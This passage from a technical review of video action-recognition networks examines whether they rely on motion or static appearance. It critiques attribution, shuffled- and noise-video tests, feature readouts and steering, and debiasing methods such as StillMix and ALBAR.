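The range for position $i$ is the length of the shortest unbroken run of frames that includes frame $i$ and has at least 97.5 per cent of the relevance:

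$$r_i=\min_{l\le i\le u}\Big\{u-l+1:\ \sum_{j=l}^{u}a_{ij}\ge 0.975\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the relevance for frame 3 of a five-frame clip is 0, 1, 8, 1 and 0 across the five frames. The middle frame has only 80 per cent of the total, so the range is three frames. Fan and colleagues average the ranges over the clip, giving more weight to positions with higher scores. They include only clips that the network classified correctly with a score above 0.5.

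The table shows their results for two networks with 16 input frames. TAM2D needs less computation than I3D. It processes spatial information within single frames and exchanges information over time only between matching locations.

| Network | Kinetics accuracy | Kinetics range | Something-Something accuracy | Something-Something range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 72.5% | 6.6 frames | 62.2% | 8.2 frames |
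| TAM2D | 73.1% | 4.9 frames | 63.0% | 7.3 frames |

Both networks have a longer range on Something-Something than on Kinetics, as expected from its labels. But on each dataset, I3D combines more frames than TAM2D and is slightly less accurate. Across 15 models trained on smaller versions of the datasets, the correlation between range and accuracy was −0.004 for Kinetics and −0.023 for Something-Something.

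The design of the network mattered much more. When Fan and colleagues widened TAM2D's temporal filters from three frames to seven, the range grew from 8.0 to 13.4 frames, while accuracy fell from 68.6 to 68.1 per cent. Increasing the input from 8 frames to 32 added only about two frames to the range, and deepening the network added less than half a frame.

This measure handles the frame-averaging model correctly, since no relevance passes from one frame to another and every range is therefore one frame. But a longer range doesn't show that a network uses motion. A filter with three equal slices doesn't detect change between frames, yet it draws relevance from all three. A wider filter will usually lengthen the range, whatever it has learned, because it draws relevance from more frames.

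It is therefore hard to tell how much of the link with architecture comes from training. Training has some effect, since the same design has a longer range on Something-Something. An untrained copy of each network would give a baseline.

Fan and colleagues also compared the range with human judgement. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues had selected 18 classes from Something-Something that people need frame order to recognise. Of these, 4 were among the 18 classes with the longest range for I3D, and 7 were for TAM2D. Fan and colleagues call this a large discrepancy, but choosing 18 of the 174 classes at random would give about 1.9 matches, so TAM2D's ranking agrees with people considerably better than chance. For the classes that people can recognise without frame order, the overlap was only two or three out of 18.

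To check that the ranges were real, they altered the clip again. For each frame position, they kept a window of frames around it and replaced the rest with copies of the window's first and last frames, which gave better results than blank frames. Accuracy stopped improving at a window of about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something, even for models with 32 input frames, so the networks evidently did not need the frames outside the window.

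The short ranges may result from averaging the scores at all positions, since each score can depend on its own part of the video while the average still covers the whole. When Fan and colleagues retrained a 16-frame TAM2D to use the score at only one position, its range grew, but accuracy fell from 62.5 to 54.0 per cent. So the way a network combines its scores also affects its range.

### Separate maps for time and space in newer models

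A transformer computes *attention weights*, which determine how much each patch of the video draws on every other patch. *STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024) uses these weights to make two maps for TimeSformer, a video transformer. The spatial map has a value for each patch in each frame, and the temporal map has one value per frame. Because the model computes the weights anyway, making both maps took only 0.16 seconds, compared with 5.59 seconds for a Shapley-based method to make a temporal map alone.

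The spatial and temporal maps do not separate motion from appearance, because in the paper's formulas a frame's temporal value is the average of the spatial values within it. A frame-averaging model could have an equally uneven temporal map if the object it relies on appears in only some frames.

Wang and Liu report that their faithfulness score rose from 0.190 to 0.844 after they deleted weak attention values from the maps. This improvement is difficult to use because they intend a high score to mean that masking the important regions changes the prediction a lot, but their printed formula subtracts the size of the change from 1. It therefore gives the highest scores to maps whose important regions can be masked without changing the prediction.

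A tester can separate space from time more cleanly in transformers that have separate attention layers for each. *SoccerLens* (Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing attribution method to two such models, MatchVision and SoccerMaster, which classify events in football broadcasts. The extension, Chefer-T, keeps one record of relevance between patches in the same frame and another of relevance between frames at the same location. The temporal record starts by linking each frame only to itself, and each temporal attention layer then adds the links that supported the predicted class.

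If a model has no temporal attention, the record never changes and all frames get equal weight, so Chefer-T passes the frame-averaging test. A link between frames does not prove that the model uses motion either, because the link can carry appearance, such as the colour of a card held up a second earlier.

To test the models, Elsharkawi and colleagues had annotators mark the evidence for 13 kinds of event in 200 clips of 30 frames each. They compared the marked frames with the frames whose average value in the attribution map was at least half the highest average. They measured overlap as the number of frames in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

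| Model | Accuracy | Temporal overlap, main evidence | Temporal overlap, all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 7.5% | 19.3% | 28.7% |
| MatchVision | 62.5% | 11.9% | 15.3% |
| SoccerMaster | 66.0% | 8.1% | 15.4% |

SigLIP is a general image and text model with no temporal attention, yet it has the highest overlap. Elsharkawi and colleagues conclude that training on football events led the other two to favour frames with broadcast graphics and similar shortcuts.

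This may be true, but the measure gives higher scores to maps that don't distinguish between frames. The annotators marked 2,209 of the 6,000 frames. A flat map would select every frame and score 2,209/6,000, or 37 per cent, which is higher than any of the three models scored. SigLIP's accuracy is also about what guessing among 13 events would give. As with optical flow, the measure compares a map with what people expect to see, so if SoccerMaster relies on broadcast graphics, a faithful map should score badly.

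Vasu and colleagues instead use the two outputs of models that predict a verb and a noun, such as "put down" and "plate". They search for an *appearance mask* of important pixels and a *motion mask* of important frames. The noun is meant to guide the appearance mask, and the verb is meant to guide the motion mask. In practice, each output influenced both masks, and the noun typically influenced the motion mask 1.23 times as strongly as the verb did.

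The classifier doesn't necessarily need motion to recognise a verb either. For "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight while the classifier stayed about 90 per cent confident. That is close to a still clip, so the classifier can apparently recognise washing from appearance alone. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a possible shortcut that needs further testing.

The shape of a temporal map can also come from the network rather than the video. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) studied VideoMamba, which reads the patches of a video one after another and keeps a running summary. One of its two passes runs backwards, so the first frame's patches enter the summary last and have faded least when the classifier uses it. Across 300 Kinetics clips, Layer-CAM, an established method, ranked the first frame highest in 87 per cent of cases, and MambaLRP, a form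 of relevance propagation, did so in 67 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

READ follows each patch's contribution through the running summary and counts evidence for and against the class separately. It ranked the first frame highest in 28 per cent of the clips. Trędowicz and colleagues then applied the methods to 40 clips of pure noise, where no frame is more informative than another. With the model trained on Something-Something, the correlation between a frame's position and its relevance was −0.72 for MambaLRP and 0.07 for READ. With the model trained on Kinetics, READ's correlation was −0.29, so some of the bias remained. The same control would suit C3D, which is biased towards the ends of a clip.

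## Varying appearance and motion independently

A still clip removes a video's motion and most of its frames at the same time. A more even test uses two altered copies of the video, one with new appearance and the original motion, and one with new motion and the original appearance. Repainting the dog, the leash and the pavement in a dog-walking video should have little effect on a model that relies on the dog's gait, and rearranging the frames should have little effect on a model that relies on the leash. The repainted copy comes close to the input that the still-frame test lacks, one that keeps a clip's motion and removes its appearance.

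### Restyled and shuffled copies

In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022), Kowal, Siam and colleagues used restyled copies of videos to examine the inside of video networks. Kowal and colleagues later extended the study to more networks and tasks. A program restyles each video by changing its colours, brightness and textures. Two copies in different styles share the same motion and are called a *dynamic pair*. A *static pair* is two copies in the same style, one with its frames shuffled. Some networks that outline objects take one colour frame and an optical flow image, so there is no frame order to shuffle. For those, the researchers randomly alter the colours that encode the flow's direction and speed.

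They then compare how each *unit* responds to the two members of a pair. A unit here is the output of one filter, averaged over the whole picture and the whole clip, so each video gives one number per unit. The correlation for unit $i$ across many pairs is

$$r_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,z_i')}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(z_i')}},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are its values for the two members. Assuming that these values follow a joint normal distribution, Kowal and colleagues treat the correlation as a lower bound on *mutual information*, the amount that one value reveals about the other.

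A unit counts as *static* if its correlation is above 0.5 only for static pairs, *dynamic* if only for dynamic pairs, *joint* if for both, and *residual* if for neither.

In most of the networks trained on Kinetics, including I3D and two transformers, almost all units in the last layer were static or joint. The main exception was SlowFast, a 3D CNN with a slow branch that takes a few widely spaced frames and a fast branch that takes many closely spaced ones. The fast branch had a substantial number of dynamic units, and it had more when trained together with the slow branch than when trained alone.

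The types of units in a network also depended on its training data. The slow branch on its own, called SlowOnly, had only static and joint units when trained on Kinetics. It had some dynamic and residual units when trained on Something-Something V2 or on Diving48, a dataset of dives that differ by as little as one rotation or flip.

### Shape survives both changes

A joint unit doesn't necessarily respond to motion. Restyling changes a dog's colour and texture, but both restyling and shuffling leave its outline in every frame. A unit that detects dog outlines in single frames would therefore pass the threshold for both kinds of pair.

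In the extended study, Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that shape confounds appearance and motion. They consider it infeasible to separate the two completely, because seeing an object move also reveals where its edges are.

A network called C2D has filters that cover one frame at a time, yet its dynamic score in the last layer was about the same as those of I3D and SlowOnly. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the 3D CNNs capture little complex motion. I think the comparison also shows that much of a network's dynamic score can come from shape.

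The static label can also mislead. Suppose a unit measures the total change between neighbouring frames. Shuffling raises its value for every video, but videos with more motion will probably still score higher than videos with less. Correlation is unaffected by uniform scaling, so the unit could be labelled static or joint even though it responds only to change between frames.

### Reading the layer percentages

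Kowal and colleagues also give each layer a static and a dynamic percentage. These look like shares of units, but the researchers compute them from the average correlations $\bar r$ in the layer:

$$\text{dynamic share}=\frac{e^{\bar r_{\text{dyn}}}}{e^{\bar r_{\text{dyn}}}+e^{\bar r_{\text{stat}}}+e^{1}}.$$

The last term represents pairs of identical videos, whose correlation is 1. (The printed formula sums the correlations over units, but they must be averaged for identical videos to give 1.) If the correlations for restyled and shuffled copies were both zero, both shares would still be 21 per cent. The correlations are easier to interpret, so the table recovers them from the published shares for the last layer of SlowOnly and of FastOnly, the fast branch on its own.

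| Network and training data | Dynamic share | Static share | Correlation, restyled copies | Correlation, shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly, Kinetics | 21.4% | 38.4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| SlowOnly, Diving48 | 23.1% | 34.0% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| SlowOnly, Something-Something (2022) | 28.2% | 30.7% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| SlowOnly, Something-Something (extended study) | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
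| FastOnly, Kinetics | 27.3% | 30.9% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| FastOnly, Diving48 | 23.8% | 27.3% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| FastOnly, Something-Something (2022) | 31.6% | 21.9% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| FastOnly, Something-Something (extended study) | 28.5% | 23.0% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Shuffling hardly affected SlowOnly's last layer after training on Kinetics, but both networks were much more sensitive to it after training on Something-Something. It is less clear whether training on Something-Something also made them less sensitive to appearance. For SlowOnly trained on that dataset, the original study implies a correlation of 0.62 between restyled copies, but the extended study implies 0.38, about the same as after training on Kinetics.

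Comparisons between datasets are also imperfect because the researchers measured each network on videos similar to its own training data. Whether a network looks biased towards static evidence depends on how drastic the restyling is, because a gentler style would raise the correlations for dynamic pairs without any change in the network.

The low dynamic scores for Diving48 surprised Kowal and colleagues, because the dataset was designed to require motion. They therefore trained and tested the two networks on shuffled frames. Both lost a smaller share of their accuracy on Diving48 than on Something-Something. Shuffled frames still show the diver's poses, which may be enough to identify many of the dives.

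### Videos made of moving noise

In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022) remove all shape from single frames by replacing the picture with noise. They start with a frame of random coloured pixels and estimate the optical flow between the first two frames of a real video. They move the random pixels along that flow to get the next noise frame, and repeat this to the end of the video. They fill any gaps this leaves with pixels from the original noise. Any single frame looks like noise, but a person doing push-ups becomes visible when the video plays.

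Some ways of moving the pixels, such as blending neighbouring ones, left artefacts that could reveal a person's outline. To check the final version, Ilic and colleagues trained an image classifier on single frames. It reached 65.6 per cent accuracy on UCF-101 and 1.1 per cent on the noise frames, which is about chance for 101 classes. It reached 29.4 per cent on images of the optical flow, so a single flow image still contains a good deal of information about the action.

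They converted all of UCF-101 this way, then trained and tested eleven video networks on the noise videos and on the originals. To compare the networks with people, they chose five actions that an image classifier often confuses: swings, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. Ten volunteers saw 20 labelled examples of each kind of video, then labelled 90 new ones. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the volunteers, some of the networks, and E2S-X3D, a new network the researchers designed after seeing the other results.

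| | 101 actions, original | 101 actions, noise | 5 actions, original | 5 actions, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 98.9 | 89.8 |
| X3D M | 81.5 | 58.2 | 98.8 | 71.5 |
| SlowFast | 82.9 | 55.4 | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Fast branch alone | 50.5 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
| I3D | 67.8 | 43.3 | 95.6 | 55.1 |
| MViT | 82.9 | 39.8 | 95.1 | 22.2 |
| E2S-X3D | 85.7 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 90.8 |

These networks trained on noise videos, so the results show how well each design can learn from motion alone, but not whether the same design uses motion when trained on ordinary videos. Some of the scores may be unreliable even as a test of design. MViT, a transformer, reached 39.8 per cent with 101 actions but was close to chance with five, which suggests that the extra training on the five actions went wrong.

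E2S-X3D, a two-stream network, matched the volunteers. When Ilic and colleagues replaced its optical flow with a second copy of the colour frames, accuracy fell by 30.7 points on the noise videos and 10.6 on the originals. The flow stream clearly helps, but it has an unusual advantage on the noise videos because its optical flow comes from the same program that the researchers used to create them.

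### People and networks without practice on noise

In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) tested whether people and networks could recognise the same five actions without training on noise. Their 22 participants learned the actions from 20 ordinary videos.

Kumar and Giese made a second set of test videos, in which 500 dots follow the flow of the original. In the noise videos, the background stays fixed unless the camera or something in the background moves. When it stays fixed, the moving area outlines the actor, so motion still reveals shape. In the dot videos, each dot disappears after eight frames and reappears at a random place, which fills the background with flicker and makes the outline harder to find.

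They built another two-stream network, CG2-X3D, which computes optical flow with a different program from the one that produced the test videos. A *coherence gate* then weakens flow that doesn't match its surroundings. If $n(y)$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of the flow at pixel $y$, the coherence at the centre of a nine-by-nine patch is

$$c=\Big\lVert \frac{1}{81}\sum_{y}n(y)\Big\rVert.$$

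The value $c$ is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they point in random directions. Arrows on neighbouring parts of a moving arm mostly point the same way, while those on flickering dots don't. The gate sets the weight to zero where $c$ is below 0.3.

All the networks in the table below were trained on Kinetics and then on ordinary videos of the five actions. Chance accuracy is 20 per cent.

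| | Ordinary videos | Noise | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| CG2-X3D | 94.8 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| CG2-X3D, flow stream only | 76.9 | 67.6 | 60.9 |
| CG2-X3D, colour stream only | 95.5 | 24.9 | 19.7 |
| CG2-X3D without the gate | 96.4 | 60.7 | 33.5 |
| I3D | 94.7 | 33.7 | 23.0 |
| SlowFast | 90.9 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| MViTv2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 20.9 |

The comparison with people is only approximate. The participants had already watched the ordinary versions of the test clips, though without learning the correct answers, and could get used to the noise during the test. They also labelled 75 clips that Kumar and Giese had selected for suitable difficulty, whereas the networks labelled all 174 test clips. Still, people evidently recognise these actions from motion much better than the standard networks do when neither has trained on noise.

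### What failure on noise means

Noise videos are off-distribution inputs too, arguably more so than still clips, so I3D's 33.7 per cent doesn't show that the network barely uses motion. Suppose a network recognises push-ups by detecting a torso that moves up and down. It relies on motion in every ordinary push-up video, but it fails on noise because its filters never detect the torso. Restyled videos are less extreme, but a unit may still respond differently to them because it has never processed painted textures, regardless of how it normally responds to motion.

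Success is more informative because no single noise frame identifies the action, so a network that labels the videos correctly must combine information from several frames. This shows that motion can be enough for the network, but not that it relies on motion when appearance is also available. For example, a network with only the colour stream of CG2-X3D does as well on ordinary videos as the full model, so the full model could make little use of the flow there.

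Noise videos are also less unfamiliar to the flow stream than to I3D, which processes the pixels directly. Flow computed from a noise video should look similar to flow computed from the original, because the movement is nearly the same. Part of the gap between I3D and CG2-X3D may therefore come from how familiar each network's input is, rather than how much each relies on motion.

Recordings from monkeys show that a visual system can support transfer from ordinary videos to noise. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) trained decoders to identify an object's direction of motion in natural videos. Some decoders used neural activity from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition, and others used the features of artificial networks. On noise versions of the videos, the neural decoders still worked well, but the decoders using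 video networks' features fell to chance.

Dunnhofer and colleagues conclude that the networks' representation of motion is tied to appearance. That fits the result, but the networks could also represent direction in noise videos with a pattern that the decoders were not trained to detect. Training a new decoder on features from the noise videos would help distinguish these explanations.

Appearance can be changed without making the video strange. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,583 free throws by 120 professional basketball players and trained networks to identify the player from full appearance, only a silhouette or only a skeleton. All three versions identified players well. When the researchers arranged the data so that each player's appearance differed between training and testing, accuracy fell sharply for the full-appearance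 networks but much less for the others.

The drop is good evidence that the full-appearance networks relied on appearance. Unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain it, because players in different jerseys are common in basketball videos. Missing motion is also unlikely to explain it, because the full videos contain the same movements as the silhouettes. The silhouette results are weaker evidence that movement alone identifies players, because a single silhouette also shows a player's posture.

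### Motion that a readout can recover

Many recent studies look for motion in a network's internal features with a readout. If the readout can identify the direction of movement, the features contain that information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network computes two features from a clip with frames $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$h_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2=x_2-x_1.$$

If the classifier's class score is $h_1$, motion has no effect on its answer, even though a readout can recover the motion perfectly from $h_2$. Camera motion could be a real example. Readouts in *What, Where, and How* (2026) recovered it well from V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, but few action labels depend on it.

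*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined the same two families of models using videos of a ball rolling across a plain floor. The videos combined eight directions with seven speeds and showed each combination from seven starting positions, with the rest of the scene fixed. Readouts could recover speed from the earliest layers, but could recover direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the networks.

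A readout can sometimes predict direction from static evidence, so it needs a baseline. In the tests for *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), readouts identified the direction of motion with 98.8 per cent accuracy from V-JEPA's features and 97.4 per cent from those of the image model SigLIP. The object's position at the first time step was enough to determine the direction. Identifying whether a video ran forwards or backwards was a better test, with 80.8 per cent accuracy for V-JEPA and 65.3 per cent for SigLIP.

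Joseph and colleagues varied the starting positions, but position still partly predicts direction, as in the moving-shape videos described earlier. They therefore trained readouts on one half of the picture and tested them on the other. These readouts began to work at about the depth where direction became available, which suggests that the features from that depth on represent direction separately from position.

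### Changing internal features

To find out what V-JEPA 2's representation of direction depends on, Joseph and colleagues changed attention in the layers where direction emerges, stopping each patch from attending to nearby patches and letting it attend more to distant ones. They measured the readout of direction with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. They also measured how well readouts could detect physically impossible events and classify ImageNet photographs.

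| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Impossible events | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches in space | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 step in time | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking attention to nearby points in space alone or in time alone hardly affected direction, but blocking both nearly eliminated it. Either route can apparently substitute for the other, like the leash and the gait in the earlier dog-walking example.

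The stable ImageNet score suggests that the intervention did not simply damage the network, but it is a weaker control for attention across time. V-JEPA 2 learned to process photographs as still clips. If the researchers presented them that way here, a patch cut off from the next time step could get the same content from a later one. Classifying objects in moving videos would be a stricter control.

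Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the direction that the features represent, a technique called *steering*. Adjusting the features along the axis of a single readout had little effect, but using 20 readouts together moved the represented direction towards a chosen target. When measured with a separate readout trained on other videos, the average error from the target fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees, which shows that the change wasn't specific to the readouts used for steering. The experiment didn't test whether the change would also make an action classifier switch from "moving something left" to "moving something right".

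Steering is much less convincing when the same readout both guides and measures it. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a readout on layer 5 of VideoMAE to distinguish possible from impossible events. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. Alam then added a multiple $\alpha$ of the readout's own weights $w$, scaled to length 1, to the features $h$ at that layer. The readout's score becomes

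$$w\cdot\Big(h+\alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert,$$

where $b$ is a constant. A large enough $\alpha$ must therefore make the readout classify every video as impossible, even if someone had trained it on random labels. Alam also found that steering had no effect in layers 6 to 11 and took this as evidence that the physical information is localised in the earlier ones. But the measurement was at layer 5, which later layers can't influence.

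The better test is to change the features and measure the effect on the model's own predictions. Kowal and colleagues set units in the last layer of SlowFast to zero and measured its accuracy on Something-Something. Removing the 70 per cent of units with the strongest dynamic scores lowered accuracy by 5 per cent more than removing the 70 per cent with the strongest static scores. The two groups must share at least 40 per cent of all units, so the difference between dynamic and static units may be larger than this comparison suggests. Zeroing so many units also gives the final classifier an unfamiliar input, though this happens in both cases.

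The same test on MATNet, a network that outlines moving objects, shows that the units' labels don't reliably indicate which ones a task requires. Kowal and colleagues used videos of camouflaged animals, which are very hard to see unless they move. Removing the most static 40 per cent of units from one of MATNet's layers reduced the score to zero. The network evidently either needed those units, even though the task depends on motion, or could not function with so many missing.

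*StaticDropout* alters the balance of static and dynamic units during training. It repeatedly finds the units that respond alike to a video and its shuffled copy, and switches those off more often than the rest. On Something-Something, the share of dynamic units in one 3D CNN rose from 18.2 per cent with ordinary dropout to 80.0 per cent with StaticDropout, while accuracy fell only from 54.6 to 54.0 per cent. StaticDropout also made networks worse at classifying shuffled videos, so the higher share of dynamic units reflected a real increase in the networks' dependence on frame order.

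## Training on still clips so that they are no longer unfamiliar

A tester can make still clips familiar to a video classifier by adding them to its training data, much as Hase and colleagues added texts with missing words. But the tester must choose a training target for the still clips, and it isn't obvious what that should be. A repeated frame from a dog-walking video could keep the label "walking the dog", or the training could penalise the classifier for recognising the action at all. The choice of target affects what a still-frame test measures afterwards.

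In one experiment, *SciVid* (2025), a benchmark of scientific video tasks, kept the original labels but repeated one frame throughout every training and test clip. It trained a readout on features from DINOv2, a frozen image network. Performance was consistently worse than with the full videos, and dropped most on FlyVsFly. Unfamiliarity can't explain the drop, because the readout had trained on still clips. But some of the drop could come from losing static evidence in the other frames.

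Most researchers who train on still clips do so to make classifiers rely less on appearance, rather than to make the clips familiar. They therefore discourage the network from recognising actions without motion.

### SCUBA and SCUFO

In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) built two sets of test clips. For SCUBA (static cues in the background), they cut the actor out of each frame of a video and pasted the cutout onto an unrelated image, which could be a photograph, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of wavy stripes. The actor still moves, but the original scenery is gone. For SCUFO (static cues in the foreground), they repeated one random frame of a SCUBA clip, which keeps the actor's clothes, equipment and pose but removes the motion.

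Both sets come from Kinetics, UCF-101 and HMDB51 (6,849 clips showing 51 actions). To check that the SCUBA clips still showed the actions, online workers judged whether the moving parts matched the label. The majority answer was yes for 85 to 96 per cent of the clips, depending on the dataset. These figures are not a fair target for a classifier, because confirming a given label is easier than choosing one out of 400.

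A classifier with high accuracy on SCUBA can do without the background, but it may still recognise archery from the bow. High accuracy on SCUFO would reveal this. Results for FAME, an earlier training method that pastes moving regions onto other backgrounds, show why both scores are needed. On HMDB51, FAME raised a small video transformer's accuracy on SCUBA from 43.9 to 51.4 per cent, but accuracy on SCUFO also rose, from 20.5 to 26.9 per cent, so some of the improvement on SCUBA probably came from the actor's appearance.

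Li and colleagues combine the two scores into *contrasted accuracy*, the share of clips that the classifier gets right in SCUBA and wrong in the matching SCUFO version:

$$\text{contrasted accuracy}=\text{SCUBA accuracy}-\text{share right in both}.$$

A classifier can therefore improve its contrasted accuracy by recognising more moving actors or by failing on more still clips.

They also made a third kind of clip, in which a motionless actor from a different action stands beside the moving one. The correct label is the moving actor's action. I'll call this the conflicting-actors test.

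### Blending a still frame into a moving clip

Li and colleagues also propose a training method, StillMix. They first train an image network to name the action from single frames and collect the frames on which it is most confident. During the main training, they repeat one of these frames to make a still clip $\bar z$ and blend it with a real clip $x$:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)\bar z,$$

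where $\lambda$ is usually close to one half. The blended clip keeps the label of $x$. A video of someone waving might have a faint golfer over it throughout, and the right answer is still "waving".

The filters from the first section show why this should favour dynamic evidence. A filter that measures only change gives $w_{+}\cdot(p_{t+1}-p_{t-1})$ on the original clip. On the blended clip, the still frame cancels, so the output has the same pattern and is exactly $\lambda$ times as large. The output of a filter that averages the frames also includes the golfer.

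On Kinetics, StillMix lowered the transformer's SCUFO accuracy from 18.2 to 5.5 per cent and raised its SCUBA accuracy from 41.7 to 44.1 per cent, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 74 per cent. On Something-Something V2, a different network's accuracy rose from 57.5 to 58.7 per cent.

Keeping the label unchanged matters. When Li and colleagues mixed the two labels in the same proportion as the pictures, one network's contrasted accuracy on HMDB51 fell from 42.1 to 19.4 per cent, below the 22.0 it reached without StillMix. The network's ordinary accuracy hardly changed. StillMix had little effect on UniFormerV2, a large model that starts from an image network, whose SCUFO accuracy on Kinetics fell only from 44.0 to 43.2 per cent.

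### Penalising recognition of a still clip

In StillMix, the network never trains on a completely still clip. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, use still clips directly. For each training clip, they repeat one of its frames to make a still clip $\bar x$ and run both through the same network. If $p$ and $\bar p$ are the predicted probabilities for the two clips and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

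$$L=-\log p_y+\log \bar p_y+\omega_1\sum_c \bar p_c\log\bar p_c+\omega_2\big\lVert\nabla_{\bar x}F(\bar x)\big\rVert_2 .$$

The first term is the usual one, which rewards the right answer on the moving clip. The second applies the same term to the still clip with its sign reversed, so training lowers the probability of the right answer there. The third is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on the still clip. The last penalises the network's output $F$ for responding strongly to small changes in the still clip, which made training more stable.

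The second term of the loss keeps falling as the probability given to a still clip's correct class approaches zero. A network with no information about a still clip from HMDB51 would give that class a probability of about 1/51, so minimising the term pushes the network below chance. According to Fioresi and colleagues, a network trained with only the first two terms still learned to recognise actions from appearance, then confidently chose a wrong class for still clips. Its SCUFO accuracy was 0.0 per cent, lower than the 2 per cent expected from guessing. That score alone doesn't prove their explanation, since a network could also score zero by giving every still clip a label that never occurs in the test.

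The results on HMDB51, in per cent, compare these training methods:

| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted accuracy | Conflicting actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 73.9 | 43.9 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 36.6 |
| StillMix | 74.8 | 51.8 | 13.4 | 40.3 | 47.4 |
| ALBAR, first two terms only | 72.6 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| ALBAR, without the last term | 72.2 | 46.8 | 0.5 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
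| ALBAR, all terms | 72.8 | 53.5 | 1.5 | 53.2 | 48.1 |

Contrasted accuracy also depended on which frame they repeated. It was 53 per cent with the middle frame or a random one, 51 per cent with the first and 49 per cent with the last. They suggest that clips often start before the action or end after it, so a still clip made from the first or last frame is too easy to tell apart from the real clip.

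Fioresi and colleagues also found a flaw in the UCF-101 version of SCUBA. Its actors had been cut out with rectangles, which carried some of the original scenery onto the new background, such as the snow around a skier. When the researchers traced the actors' outlines instead, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 42.3 to 18.8 per cent. Much of the higher accuracy had probably come from the leftover scenery, though a tight outline may also remove useful equipment. On the corrected clips, StillMix reached 24.7 per cent and ALBAR 26.3 per cent.

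### A separate stream for static evidence

In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) train the main network, a TimeSformer, on normal clips. They give the still clips to a second network, the *biased stream*, which has to name the action from static evidence. Training then pushes the main network's features to be statistically independent of the biased stream's.

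The biased stream is either a frame-averaging image network or a second TimeSformer that receives altered clips, alternating between shuffled frames and a single repeated frame. Bao, Yu and Kong (2021) had used a similar arrangement in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, with one branch for shuffled features and another with flat filters.

Some versions add a scene loss. A frozen scene-recognition network labels the scene in one frame. Training then rewards the biased stream for predicting that label and penalises the main network when its features encode it.

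The main test pastes actors onto backgrounds from videos of other actions. The table gives the results without the scene loss for UCF-101 and 32 Kinetics classes. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues identified these 32 as classes that people needed frame order to recognise.

| Dataset and biased stream | Accuracy on ordinary clips | Named the actor's action | Named the background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
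| Kinetics classes, none | 80.9 | 9.6 | 36.3 |
| Kinetics classes, image network | 76.8 | 16.1 | 33.7 |
| Kinetics classes, altered clips | 74.5 | 16.1 | 30.7 |
| UCF-101, none | 91.8 | 19.6 | 32.7 |
| UCF-101, image network | 88.9 | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| UCF-101, altered clips | 91.3 | 25.7 | 25.7 |

Both forms make the network follow the actor more often, but on the Kinetics classes it still follows the background more often. Adding the scene loss to the version with altered clips after 15 epochs reduced background errors slightly further, to 29.4 per cent, but correct answers also fell, to 14.6 per cent.

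Statistical independence was a poor guide to bias. On the Kinetics classes, the version whose two sets of features were most independent ranked second of six for accuracy at naming the action with the actor removed, relative to its ordinary accuracy. The estimate of independence may also be noisy, because each training step computes it from only 13 or 17 clips.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested two groups of 13 classes from UCF-101, one meant to require several frames and the other meant to be easy to classify with shuffled frames. Their method helped on both. The comparison between the groups is less clear because both include basketball dunks and front crawl.

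### A classifier that detects stillness

Training on still clips removes the problem with models A and B, whose training did not include such clips. But if the training target for every still clip is "no answer", a low score on still clips shows mainly that the training worked. The network may behave differently on clips that contain motion.

Suppose a classifier contains a frame-averaging model $q$ and a stillness detector:

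$$P(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the same probability for every class} & \text{if the frames are nearly identical},\\ q(x) & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

This classifier does as well on ALBAR's three still-clip terms as a network with no knowledge of still clips could. On a still clip, it gives all 51 classes, including the right one, a probability of 1/51, and small changes to the clip don't affect its output. Yet in a moving clip, it recognises dog walking from the leash and would give the same answer if the frames were shuffled. Detecting a still clip is easy, since a filter that measures only change outputs zero everywhere on one.

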